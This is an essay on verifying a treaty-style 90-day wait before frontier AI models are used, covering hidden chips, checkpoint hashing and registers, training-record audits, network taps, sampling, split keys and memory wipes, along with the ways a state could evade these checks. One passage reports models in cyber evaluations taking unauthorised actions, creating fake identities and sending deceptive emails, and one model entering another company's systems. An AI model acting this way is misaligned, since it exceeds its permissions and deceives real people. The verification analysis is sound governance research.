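To run a model, its owner has to fit the weights into the memory of a group of chips, with room left for the text the model is working on. Developers seldom publish the size of frontier models, but 2 trillion weights is a plausible example. At one byte each, they fill 2 terabytes. An Nvidia B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so 11 chips can hold the weights alone, and 16 can hold them with about a third of the memory left over. Sixteen chips make up two ordinary AI servers, which draw about 30 kilowatts before cooling, far less than a supermarket.

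Newer chips make hiding easier because they have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the H100, introduced in 2022, has 80. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a full byte also halves the space, usually with a small loss of quality. The table shows how many chips one copy needs under different assumptions, with working memory equal to half the size of the weights.

| Model | Size of weights | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 192 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
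|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion weights, half a byte each | 1 TB | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 trillion weights, one byte each | 2 TB | 38 | 16 | 11 |
| 2 trillion weights, two bytes each | 4 TB | 75 | 32 | 21 |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 10 TB | 188 | 79 | 53 |

Even the largest model in the table, run on the oldest chips, needs fewer than 200 of them per copy. A state with hundreds of thousands of chips could fail to account for that many through record-keeping errors alone. Thousands of copies would be harder to hide. Five thousand copies of the 2-trillion-weight model, at 16 chips each, would need 80,000 chips and about 145 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city uses.

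Secret research might not need so many chips. OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, or 1.9 agents running around the clock. A laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would have 1,900 agents running at any time. One copy of a model can serve many agents at once, because the chips apply the same weights to a whole batch of requests. If each copy served 30 agents, the laboratory would need 64 copies, or about 1,000 chips drawing 2 megawatts.

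An estimate based on spending is much higher. If each of the 1,000 researchers used $2,400 of AI a day, the laboratory's spending would be enough to rent 25,000 chips at $4 an hour each, and those chips would draw about 45 megawatts. This is probably too high, because list prices include profit. The estimate of 1,000 chips may be too low, because agents on long tasks use a lot of working memory, so fewer of them can share a copy of the model. The difference matters to a verifier because 1,000 chips would fit in a modest warehouse, while 25,000 need a purpose-built data centre with its own substation.

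Research also requires chips for experiments, but a state could hide a secret programme's experiments among permitted ones, because Version B lets the developer train other models during the wait. The state could run the delayed model on hidden chips, take the model's ideas and code to a declared laboratory, and test them there as if the laboratory's staff had come up with them. Version B forbids this, but an inspector at the laboratory would see only what looked like permitted experiments.

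### Whether a few hidden copies matter

Some would say that a verifier can ignore small breaches. One copy of a model serving 30 agents for 90 days provides 64,800 hours of work, about as much as 125 full-time workers in the same period, if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. That is useful, but it is far less than a laboratory gets from openly running thousands of agents on slightly older models. It would probably not change which country built the next frontier model first. On this view, the verifier should look for large clusters and accept that a few servers will go undetected.

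The reply works for research but not for cyber operations. An attacker who finds one unknown flaw in widely used software may be able to enter thousands of systems, and the flaw stays useful until somebody fixes it, which may be long after the 90 days. A small team can therefore do a lot of damage. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in July 2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber evaluations, as Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, as an intelligence agency would. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, after a contractor's mistake left it connected to the internet.

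These episodes happened in tests, which normally take far fewer chips than a laboratory's research. They don't show how much a new model adds to what an agency could already do with a model 90 days older. The gain may be small for some models, but it could be large for one as good at finding flaws as Mythos.

Governments can also keep a small operation secret more easily than companies can. A company that wants its new model to speed up research has to give it to hundreds or thousands of employees, some of whom talk to journalists. An intelligence service could give a single copy to a dozen people with security clearances, in a building that no inspector may enter. Checks that reliably find clusters of a few thousand chips could therefore give a state much of what it wants from a waiting period if its main aim is to slow AI-driven research. If it wants the wait to protect its networks, it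 should assume that the rival's intelligence service may have the model from the first day, unless the risk of discovery deters that service.

### Proving that nobody used the model

One authentic record can prove a positive claim such as "We tested the model on 5 March", but no single record can prove a negative one such as "We did not use the model between 1 March and 30 May". A single record of real work during that period would disprove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges of checking AI agreements, and rates rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable for now.

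To confirm that a state is not using a frontier model internally, a verifier would need reliable records for nearly all of the state's capable chips. Suppose a state has a million chips capable of running a frontier model, and the verifier has complete, trustworthy records for 95% of them. The other 50,000 chips could run 3,125 copies of the 2-trillion-weight model. If the records covered 99.9%, the remaining 1,000 chips could still run 62 copies. To rule out even one copy, the verifier could miss no more than 15 of the million chips.

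The usual way to prove a negative is to prove something that rules it out, as a suspect does with an alibi. An arms inspector can show that a missile is not on a launcher by confirming that it is in a sealed store. This method fails for a model's weights because they can be copied. The registered copy might stay under seal for all 90 days while the army used a duplicate made the night before registration.

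A chip, however, can only be in one place. If a state can show that a chip spent the whole period on other listed work, it has shown that the chip did not run the delayed model, no matter how many copies of the weights exist. The state would have to account for every capable chip in the country this way, hour by hour, and the account would cover only the chips it had declared.

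## Registering models and dating them

An inspector who finds a model running on a declared chip still needs to know whether that model has finished its 90-day wait. The two states therefore need a register of the date each model file began its wait, with entries that neither state can change later. Developers can register a fingerprint of each file instead of the file itself, so that neither state has to give the other its models.

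### Fingerprinting a checkpoint

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer that hands over a file's hash has therefore committed to that exact file without showing it to anyone, which cryptographers call a hash commitment.

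Under the example rule, a registration on 1 March could go as follows:

1. The developer freezes one checkpoint and collects everything needed to run it, including the weights, the layout of the network and the table that converts text into numbers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would add scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.
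2. A program cuts these files into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results together in pairs until one number is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the developer can later prove that one block belongs to the registered file while keeping the others hidden.
3. The developer hashes that number together with a long, secret random number. Without this step, a rival that had stolen a copy of the weights could hash the copy and confirm that it was genuine.
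4. The developer signs the final fingerprint and sends it to the other government and to an independent body. Each returns a signed and dated receipt.

Evaluators can't learn the model's size, design or abilities from the fingerprint, and the file behind it might not even contain a model, so an entry is of little use until someone checks that file. Suppose evaluators want to test the model on 20 April. The developer loads the file and the secret number onto a computer with no outside connections, which repeats the hashing. If the result matches the fingerprint from 1 March, the evaluators know this is the registered file.

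Both sides have to trust that computer, because the developer worries about losing the weights and the evaluators worry about a faked match. *A system overview* proposes that several machines, built by different parties, repeat the calculation and compare results, so that neither state relies on the other's chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider using the protected areas inside some AI chips, which can run only code that both parties have approved. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

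### Dating the file from both sides

The receipt proves that the file existed no later than 1 March. The developer cannot backdate the entry, because the rival holds the receipt. If the developer fears that the rival will deny having received anything, it can also print the fingerprint in a newspaper, since the fingerprint does not reveal the file's contents.

This stops a state from claiming that a wait began earlier than it did, but it does not stop a developer from finishing a model in November, using it all winter and registering it on 1 March as if it were new. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence that the model did not exist before a certain date.

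If a digital record includes a random number that a public service announced at noon on 28 February, the record must be at least that recent, because nobody could have known the number earlier. Kidnappers use the same method when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set both limits on a date. Output that depends on a value from the verifier must come after that value, and sharing results regularly shows that they existed by a certain time.

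The number has to affect the training. If it were only attached to a file, a developer could add February's number to November's weights. For example, the number could determine the order in which the training program reads its data, because a different order leads to different weights. If the developer gets a new number each morning and sends off a fingerprint each evening, every day's training falls between two known times. The verifier still has to repeat some of the training to confirm that the weights came from that order of data.

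### How an accurate register can mislead

Accurate dates are no help if a developer uses a model secretly and registers it late or not at all.

The developer could also register a weaker version of the model, such as a checkpoint from two weeks before the end of training or one deliberately trained to do badly at hacking. Evaluators would spend the 90 days testing that version, and the developer would then deploy the stronger one. The two files have different fingerprints, so this works only if nobody checks which file is running. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, with an amount of work that does not grow with the length of training. Such a proof would help to establish how good the registered file is, but it would not show that the developer had nothing better.

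Finally, the developer could register the final model but leave a late checkpoint off the register.

### Tying a model to its training history

These tricks get harder if the developer has to register the training as well as the result. Research on how to do this began with disputes over stolen models. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that owners save checkpoints during training and record the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals, starting from the saved checkpoint and using the same data, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow a small difference because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. A thief would have only the final weights, and the researchers argued that inventing the earlier checkpoints would take at least as much computing as real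 training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that forgers could defeat the check with little computing, and concluded that a provably robust version would need a better theory of how deep learning works.

A treaty needs even more than the 2021 method promised, because a state might willingly spend more than the cost of training to hide a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set that higher standard for what they call proof of training data. Their main defence is to calculate the program's random seed from the training data:

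seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is a small random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer swaps a single document, the order changes completely and no longer matches the saved checkpoints. Negotiators could use the public random number of the day for r, so that the seed would also show that training began after that day.

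Choi and colleagues also found that a model remembers text it has just trained on better than other text, and that this effect gradually fades. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows the effect for the documents that the developer says came just before it. In experiments on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, testing 1% of the data was enough to expose made-up checkpoints. The new tests added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. However, they could miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few training intervals, and the verifier had to see the data, weights and code. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, so developers cannot fix the order of the data in advance. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023, because much of a frontier model's ability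 comes from reinforcement learning.

A verifier has to repeat only a small number of intervals. If a share *s* of the record is false, the chance that *k* random draws all miss the false part is at most (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SciCheck* that if a tenth of the record is false, 29 draws catch the developer at least 95% of the time, however long the run. The verifier must choose the intervals with a random number that appears only after the developer has committed the whole record. The end of each interval must also match the start of the next, and the end of the last must match the registered model, or the developer could submit an honest record of a different run.

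Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with 10 draws on models with at most 500,000 weights. When a tenth of the record was fabricated, between 31% and 49% of runs passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. No run passed with half the record fabricated. Sampling is also weak against small amounts of tampering. In these experiments, a trainer who tampered with only one interval would have had at least an 88% chance of going undetected.

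In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested their system on models with up to 2 billion weights. It keeps a signed record of every update to the weights and repeats about 1% of the updates during training, which slowed their largest run by at most 19%. Each entry includes a compact summary of the weights, which lets a verifier later match a checkpoint to its place in the record. The fast version relies on monitoring software that runs on the trainer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the software's behaviour. That assumption may be acceptable for academic research, their intended use, but a government is unlikely to make it about a rival with a large intelligence service. Their largest model was also a thousandth the size of one with 2 trillion weights.

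A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so the verifier would see nothing secret. Baker and colleagues had estimated that proving a whole training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a much cheaper design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer commits to the data, starting weights and training plan in advance, then publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network record what passes between servers. An auditor later picks random points in the run, and the developer proves only those. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has yet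 tested the whole design. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each word, as many frontier models do.

### When a new version inherits the wait

Developers rarely deploy exactly the file that came out of training. They compress it to run on fewer chips, fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular job), or distil it by training a smaller model on its answers. Each result has a new fingerprint that gives no hint of the original. An agreement could treat them like this:

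| New version | Waiting period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Same dates as the parent | Evaluators repeat the compression and compare fingerprints |
| Fine-tuned copy | Its own 90 days, except for agreed small repairs | Record of the further training |
| Distilled model | No use before the parent's wait ends, and its own 90 days if it is a frontier model | Record of where its training data came from |

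A developer will want to prove that a version descends from a model that has completed its delay, and to deny that it descends from one that has not. Descent is easier to establish in the first case, because the developer will cooperate. Most compression programs can be set to give the same output every time, so evaluators can run one on the registered parent and compare the result with the developer's version. For fine-tuning, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a cryptographic proof that a model came from a known starting model through a declared training program.

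If the developer denies that one model descends from another, the verifier has to look for similarities in their weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights are spread in certain parts of each layer, on the theory that further training leaves this pattern largely intact. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven such tests on small models whose ancestry is known, some of them fine-tuned, pruned or stored at lower precision. Its final comparison of language models, each with about 30 million weights, uses 45 pairs, of which 24 are unrelated. A test that classified all 24 unrelated pairs correctly could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%, which is too high for accusing another state of breaking a treaty. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) calls research on detecting fine-tuned descendants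 relatively limited, and notes that one early method needed the fine-tuning data, which a cheating developer would not provide.

Distilled models are even harder to link to the models they came from. *Training Leaves Traces* counts them as unrelated to their teachers, which makes sense for a test of weights because the student starts from its own random weights. Other traces may also be faint. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares two models of the same design and nearly the same size, one distilled from larger models and the other trained without a teacher. Both scored 0.831 on its probe of how models represent truth internally. That is only one property, and a test designed to detect distillation might do better. For now, a verifier would have to rely on training records. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could show where synthetic training data came from by providing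 the program that generated it.

### A run with 360 checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model of 2 trillion weights from 1 December to 1 March and saves a checkpoint every six hours, 360 in all. The fingerprints together take up less than 12 kilobytes. Each checkpoint holds 4 terabytes of weights at two bytes per weight, and the extra information needed to resume training might bring it to 28 terabytes. All 360 checkpoints would then take up about 10 petabytes, which would still cost little to store compared with the cost of training.

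Each evening, the developer sends the verifier the day's four fingerprints and a fingerprint of the next day's data. The verifier returns a receipt and then a random number that determines the order of that data. On 1 March the developer registers checkpoint 360, whose wait ends on 30 May.

The other 359 checkpoints should not start waiting periods of their own. If they did, the developer could use each one 90 days after saving it and switch to a new model every six hours, much faster than anyone could test them. For the same reason, a developer that selects a February checkpoint in May should not be able to count the time since February toward the waiting period.

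The verifier draws 29 of the 360 intervals. Repeating them takes 174 hours on as many chips as the original run used, or about 8% of its computing. If the run cost $100 million, the check would cost about $8 million. Repeating shorter intervals would take less computing and give the same confidence, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Liu and Sharma avoid the extra storage by repeating updates while the necessary data is still in the computers' memory. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from only the most recent steps, perhaps 100. To test earlier steps, an auditor would need the developer to recreate their weights from older checkpoints.

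Suppose all 29 intervals match. The verifier then has good evidence that most of the record is genuine, and the daily random numbers date the final stretch of training to the end of February. Suppose also that on 24 February someone copied checkpoint 340 to a military laboratory, which spent three weeks training it to find flaws in software. The register would still be accurate and every interval would still match, because nobody had altered the registered run. The laboratory could start using its model in mid-March, more than ten weeks before the wait for checkpoint 360 ended.

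### Models that nobody registers

A stricter duty to register does not stop a state from hiding a model. *A system overview* would require developers to commit every checkpoint, but a state that hides a model can hide its checkpoints too. Nguyen and colleagues designed their system for scientists, who may experiment freely and submit only the runs they want checked. A government could likewise register only the models it wants checked.

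The register is more useful if it also serves as a whitelist. Baker and colleagues list such a rule, which requires any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. An inspector who found the laboratory's model running would then not have to trace it to checkpoint 340. Developers would have to register every file format they use, because saving the same weights in a different format changes the fingerprint.

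Registration can prove that a state declared a particular file by a particular date. With a sampled training record, it can also give good evidence that the file came from the declared run. It cannot prove that no other model exists, because the register looks the same whether or not the state has an undeclared one. Evidence of an undeclared model has to come from the chips that ran it or from people who knew about it.

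## Checking what declared data centres are running

A data centre's operator keeps logs of what its chips do, but a rival government would have little reason to trust them, since the operator could leave entries out. The logs also contain customers' messages and trade secrets that the operator would refuse to hand over. A verifier therefore needs records that the operator cannot edit, and a way to check those records without seeing their contents.

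*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft that suggests a whitelist of approved models, sets out a design for both. Its author, Naci Cankaya, assumes two hostile states with the best hackers in the world. Nobody has built the whole system, but Cankaya wants operators to be able to fit the equipment to existing AI chips within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the chips' cost.

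### One request from start to finish

The design divides a data centre into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips. Information can enter or leave a group only through cables fitted with a network tap, a device that records the data passing through. Similar devices are already in use for trading at the German stock exchange, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

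Suppose a developer registers a new model on 1 March, and on 10 April one of its engineers asks a model to find a bug in a program. The check on that request would go like this:

1. The request arrives over the tapped cable, the chips run the model, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap does not interpret any of this. It cuts the traffic into blocks and calculates a hash of each, the same kind of fingerprint that identifies a registered checkpoint.
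2. Only the hashes leave the building, along an optical fibre. A piece of fused glass splits the light, so both states receive the same signal. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original data and writes a list of what each stretch of it contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice in through a one-way link.
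5. The operator delivers the data behind those hashes to a sealed room in its own data centre, along with the model's weights and a description of the hardware and software that ran it. The room holds three small sets of computers. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
6. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the request again and compares the new answer with the recorded one.
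7. If the three sets reach the same verdict, the room sends out a reply in a form that both states agreed beforehand. When nothing is wrong, the reply might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

Scher and Thiergart had called it "a tall order" to build computing facilities that both rivals trust to re-run each other's work. Cankaya's sealed room avoids the need for jointly trusted computers by containing separate sets. Fast AI chips are so complicated that even their owner can't be sure they haven't been tampered with, so a much simpler computer controls them. It gives the chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

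Re-running is useful only if it reproduces an honest operator's results. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies between machines. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested two widely used programs for running models. The programs' results were exactly repeatable if the operator recorded details such as the type of chip and the number of requests in each batch, and avoided a few operations that finish in an unpredictable order. An emulator also matched the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit without using those chips. But the emulator is slow, and Cankaya demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights, 1/500 the size of the 2-trillion-weight example.

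### Using the whitelist to check version B

Version B bans real work with a waiting model. To check the request of 10 April under this version, the computers in the sealed room hash the weights the operator supplied and look for the hash in the register. If that model's wait ended before 10 April, the request passes. If the wait runs until 30 May, the operator has broken the rule, unless the request was a permitted test.

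An operator that had secretly used the waiting model could deliver the weights of an older, approved one. But the older model would almost certainly give a different answer from the one the tap recorded, so the re-run would fail. The verifier only has to establish that the model named by the operator did not produce the recorded answer, and doesn't need to find out which model did.

Checking the whitelist establishes which model ran, but not what it was used for. If both states have agreed on a fixed set of test questions, the room's computers can check whether a request to the waiting model is one of them. For open-ended testing, someone has to judge whether a request was a test or work. Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors read the sampled requests inside the sealed room to make that judgment. The inspectors would make mistakes, and Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a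 forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. Negotiators could avoid much of this problem by allowing only listed tests in version B, but testing would then be less thorough.

Training, which version B permits for other models during the wait, is harder to check. Chips across the whole cluster exchange far more data in training than a finished model exchanges with its users. The operator would have to put the entire cluster behind one set of taps, or tap the very fast cables between chips and record random samples. Cankaya recommends starting with models in use and auditing trained models afterwards until checks on training are ready. Until then, a verifier would have little evidence that a declared training cluster was not also running the waiting model.

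### How many requests to re-run

The sampling formula for training records also works for requests. If a share *f* of all workloads breaks the rule, the chance that *n* random samples catch at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For *f* = 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of detection, because 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999.

| Samples | Chance of a catch if 1% of workloads break the rule | If 0.1% do | If 0.01% do |
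|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A larger data centre does not need more samples than a smaller one. Cankaya's draft gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. To take 3,000 samples from a day's requests, the verifier would re-run one in 5.7 million.

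In that fleet, a share of 0.1% would be 17 million requests a day, enough for a valuable secret programme. The verifier can find smaller violations by repeating the check daily. For example, a state with a million declared chips might run one secret copy of the 2-trillion-weight model on 16 of them, or 0.0016% of its computing. With 3,000 samples a day across all the chips, the verifier would have a 4.7% chance of catching the copy on any one day. The cumulative chance passes 25% after six days and reaches 98.7% by the end of the 90-day wait. If the loss from discovery is four times the gain from cheating, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection is about 25%.

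These figures depend on each sample covering the same amount of computing. If the verifier sampled by request, a research task that ran all night would be no more likely to be checked than a one-line question. A state that used the secret copy for a single day would face only the 4.7% risk at first. But the operator has to keep the original data, so a verifier that later received a tip about that day could take about 187,000 samples from it, which would give a 95% chance of finding the copy.

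Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room, because the verifier's machines would never handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya's draft estimates, from published results for a model with 13 billion weights, that one proof takes about 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 28 chips could produce proofs for 3,000 requests a day. A model 100 times larger would need about 280 chips if proving time keeps growing as it did in the tests. But such systems usually reveal the model's layout, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding.

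### Telling a fault from a breach

If the operator cannot produce data that match a recorded hash, it has clearly failed the check. A mismatch in the re-run is harder to interpret, because the operator may have lied about the model, its staff may have recorded the wrong software version, or a chip may have made an error. Hardware failures can also cut answers off halfway, and a verifier outside the building sees only that the answers stopped. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses failure rates published by Meta to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

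False alarms limit how small a breach the verifier can recognise. Suppose one honest workload in 10,000 fails its re-run. Over a 90-day waiting period, 270,000 samples would produce 27 false alarms, while the single secret copy would add about four real ones. That evidence would be too weak to accuse a nuclear power of cheating. A breach involving 0.1% of workloads would add 270 mismatches and stand out. To keep false alarms below one per waiting period, fewer than one honest workload in 270,000 could fail its re-run. Exact re-running would therefore help a verifier looking for a few copies more than extra samples would.

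The verifier can also investigate a mismatch by re-running many more workloads from the same chips in the surrounding hours. It should find more mismatches if a secret model ran all day, but none if the cause was a passing fault. The states could do this without disclosing anything new.

Readers of the draft were not satisfied. One objected that AI inspectors will raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal error rate until the verifier learned to dismiss anomalies. This objection is strong against checking the purpose of each request, but weaker against the whitelist check, where the weights either match an entry or don't. Cankaya recognises the danger and cites the overconfident intelligence on Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. The draft calls for tests to show what false alarms typically look like. It also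 calls for an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but it does not specify those steps.

### Recording everything

These percentages apply only to recorded work. No amount of sampling will find a secret copy running on a declared chip with an untapped connection. The design therefore relies heavily on ordinary physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would monitor who enters the building, what they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious radio or sound signals. Inspectors from both sides would occasionally take optical parts away to examine them.

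Cankaya and colleagues have specified a tap that needs no processor trusted by both sides, for use on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Each state supplies half of the randomness the device uses, so neither can choose the random numbers. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not built or tested one. The design works only if data cannot leave the cluster except through the tap, and they leave the physical monitoring needed to guarantee this to others.

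The tap also does not stop anyone from running a forbidden model inside the cluster, but it makes the results hard to get out unnoticed. The researchers do not expect to eliminate hidden communication. They want to reduce it to a very small amount, which will require exact re-running as well. That amount would be of little use to a laboratory that wanted thousands of agents to write code, though it might be enough for an intelligence service, since a few pages of text can describe a serious software flaw.

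The record must also account for everything that leaves the cluster. Much of this traffic, such as remote logins, file transfers and the messages that coordinate the servers, is unrelated to users' requests, and Cankaya's draft leaves open how much of it operators could explain. A reader warned that making all of a company's software give exactly repeatable results would slow down honest work and encourage companies to move that work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that repeatable results are already normal for models in use, citing code from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reader accepted this for models in use but not for training.

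### Inside the chip or outside it

Cankaya's taps belong to one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Three layers are technical, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues intend each layer to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Technical layer | How it works | Main strength | What researchers still have to do |
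|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Potentially the most complete view of what the chip did | Produce designs that rivals can check, and get chipmakers to adopt them |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Operators can add some versions to existing chips | Show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work, and build suitable taps |
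| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and secure computers check that declared work accounts for it | Operators can add them to existing chips | Predict the power use of each workload, and detect programs written to fool the check |

Chips with some of these security features are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 has secret keys installed at the factory and can sign a report about the software it has loaded. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document using such reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates them as a near-term option for regulating models in use, because cloud companies already have the equipment and could adapt it if a regulator gave them two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 hardware mechanisms, concludes instead that chip reports still need research and development before governments could rely on them.

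Much of the disagreement is about who has to believe the report. An American regulator could reasonably trust Nvidia's signature. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a report from an American data centre when an American company made both the chip and its keys, and the US government would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip in China. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. New hardware would also take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own computing, and another four years before enough of them were in use.

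Outside devices are therefore the better choice for an agreement in the next few years, though they are not ready either. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Their layers would suit a rule against deploying a waiting model to a whole company or the public, but they might not detect a copy running on 16 chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. It could confirm that the declared chips are where the state says they are, but an inspector cannot see which model a chip is running.

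### Sealing the weights for version C

For version C, sealing one disk is not enough, because the developer may have another copy. The states could instead share control of the weights through encryption. The developer encrypts the file and splits the key into two numbers, one random and the other equal to the key minus the random number. Each state keeps one. Neither number is any use alone, so both states must contribute theirs before anyone can run the model.

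This gives the rival a veto. On 30 May it could invent a complaint and withhold its number, leaving the owner unable to use its own model. The parties could instead divide the key among the two states and a neutral body so that any two of the three could rebuild it. The rival could not then block the release by itself, but the owner could start early if it persuaded the neutral body to help. Ansari examines a similar proposal, in which several governments would have to sign before a large training run could begin. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative, partly because nobody has settled which governments should sign or what happens if one does not respond.

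Joint keys also cannot control copies that the developer made before the weights were encrypted. The weights stay unencrypted in the training cluster until the run ends. To rule out such copies, the operator would have to keep that cluster behind taps, encrypt the final weights and late checkpoints there, and then prove that nothing remained on the machines.

A verifier can check that a machine's memory holds no model by having the machine fill it with other data. The verifier sends a short starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A machine that had kept a model in memory would be missing some of the data and could not recalculate it in time.

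Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has tried this. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes a first test that overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and all of an attached disk. The firm then tested a server with Nvidia H200 chips, using a time limit of one millisecond. The server's processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, so the engineers chose data that would take at least 65,536 steps to recreate.

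From these results, Amodo estimates that one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes to wipe without its disks, and more than 24 hours with them. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to an average of about 160. A test site for version C would do better to keep disks out of its AI servers, so that the operator could wipe the servers between sessions. All connected machines must run the wipe at the same time, or data could move from one to another and back. Some memory always goes unwiped because the wiping program needs space. Amodo expects to get this below 1 gigabyte, which is far too little to hold a frontier model unless about a thousand machines each kept a different piece.

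Erasure gives the verifier good evidence about the machines it covers, but it cannot show that nobody carried a disk out of the building beforehand. The taps and guards therefore have to be in place before training ends, so version C requires more preparation than version B.

### What a rival could learn

Governments have security reasons to refuse this kind of access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the monitored state, and that often no arrangement does both. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a missile factory is idle also learns where to bomb it. They find this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in the rivalries between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the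 Cold War.

Checking AI workloads also risks exposing secrets. To re-run a request, the sealed room needs the weights, the software and the text of the request, which could include a bank's customer records or military plans. Cankaya proposes deciding in advance what the room may disclose. The verifier's computer can examine the secrets, but only a message that the prover has also checked can leave the room. *A system overview* says the room needs much tighter protection than the rest of the data centre, because even a few leaked bits could matter there. A compromised machine could leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room might be as small as three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole building, but a state with many data centres would need many such rooms or a safe way to move data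 between sites.

This answers the objection about trade secrets better than the one about war. Inspectors who visit a data centre learn where it is, whatever encryption it uses. The verifier would also learn how many chips the state has, and perhaps how busy they are, since more traffic produces more hashes unless the operator pads the signal. Admitting inspectors would reveal much more about an army than about American and Chinese companies, which already advertise their largest data centres, and this adds to the pressure for a military exemption.

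### The first pilots

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on one rack of H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that can compare answers even when rounding makes them differ slightly.

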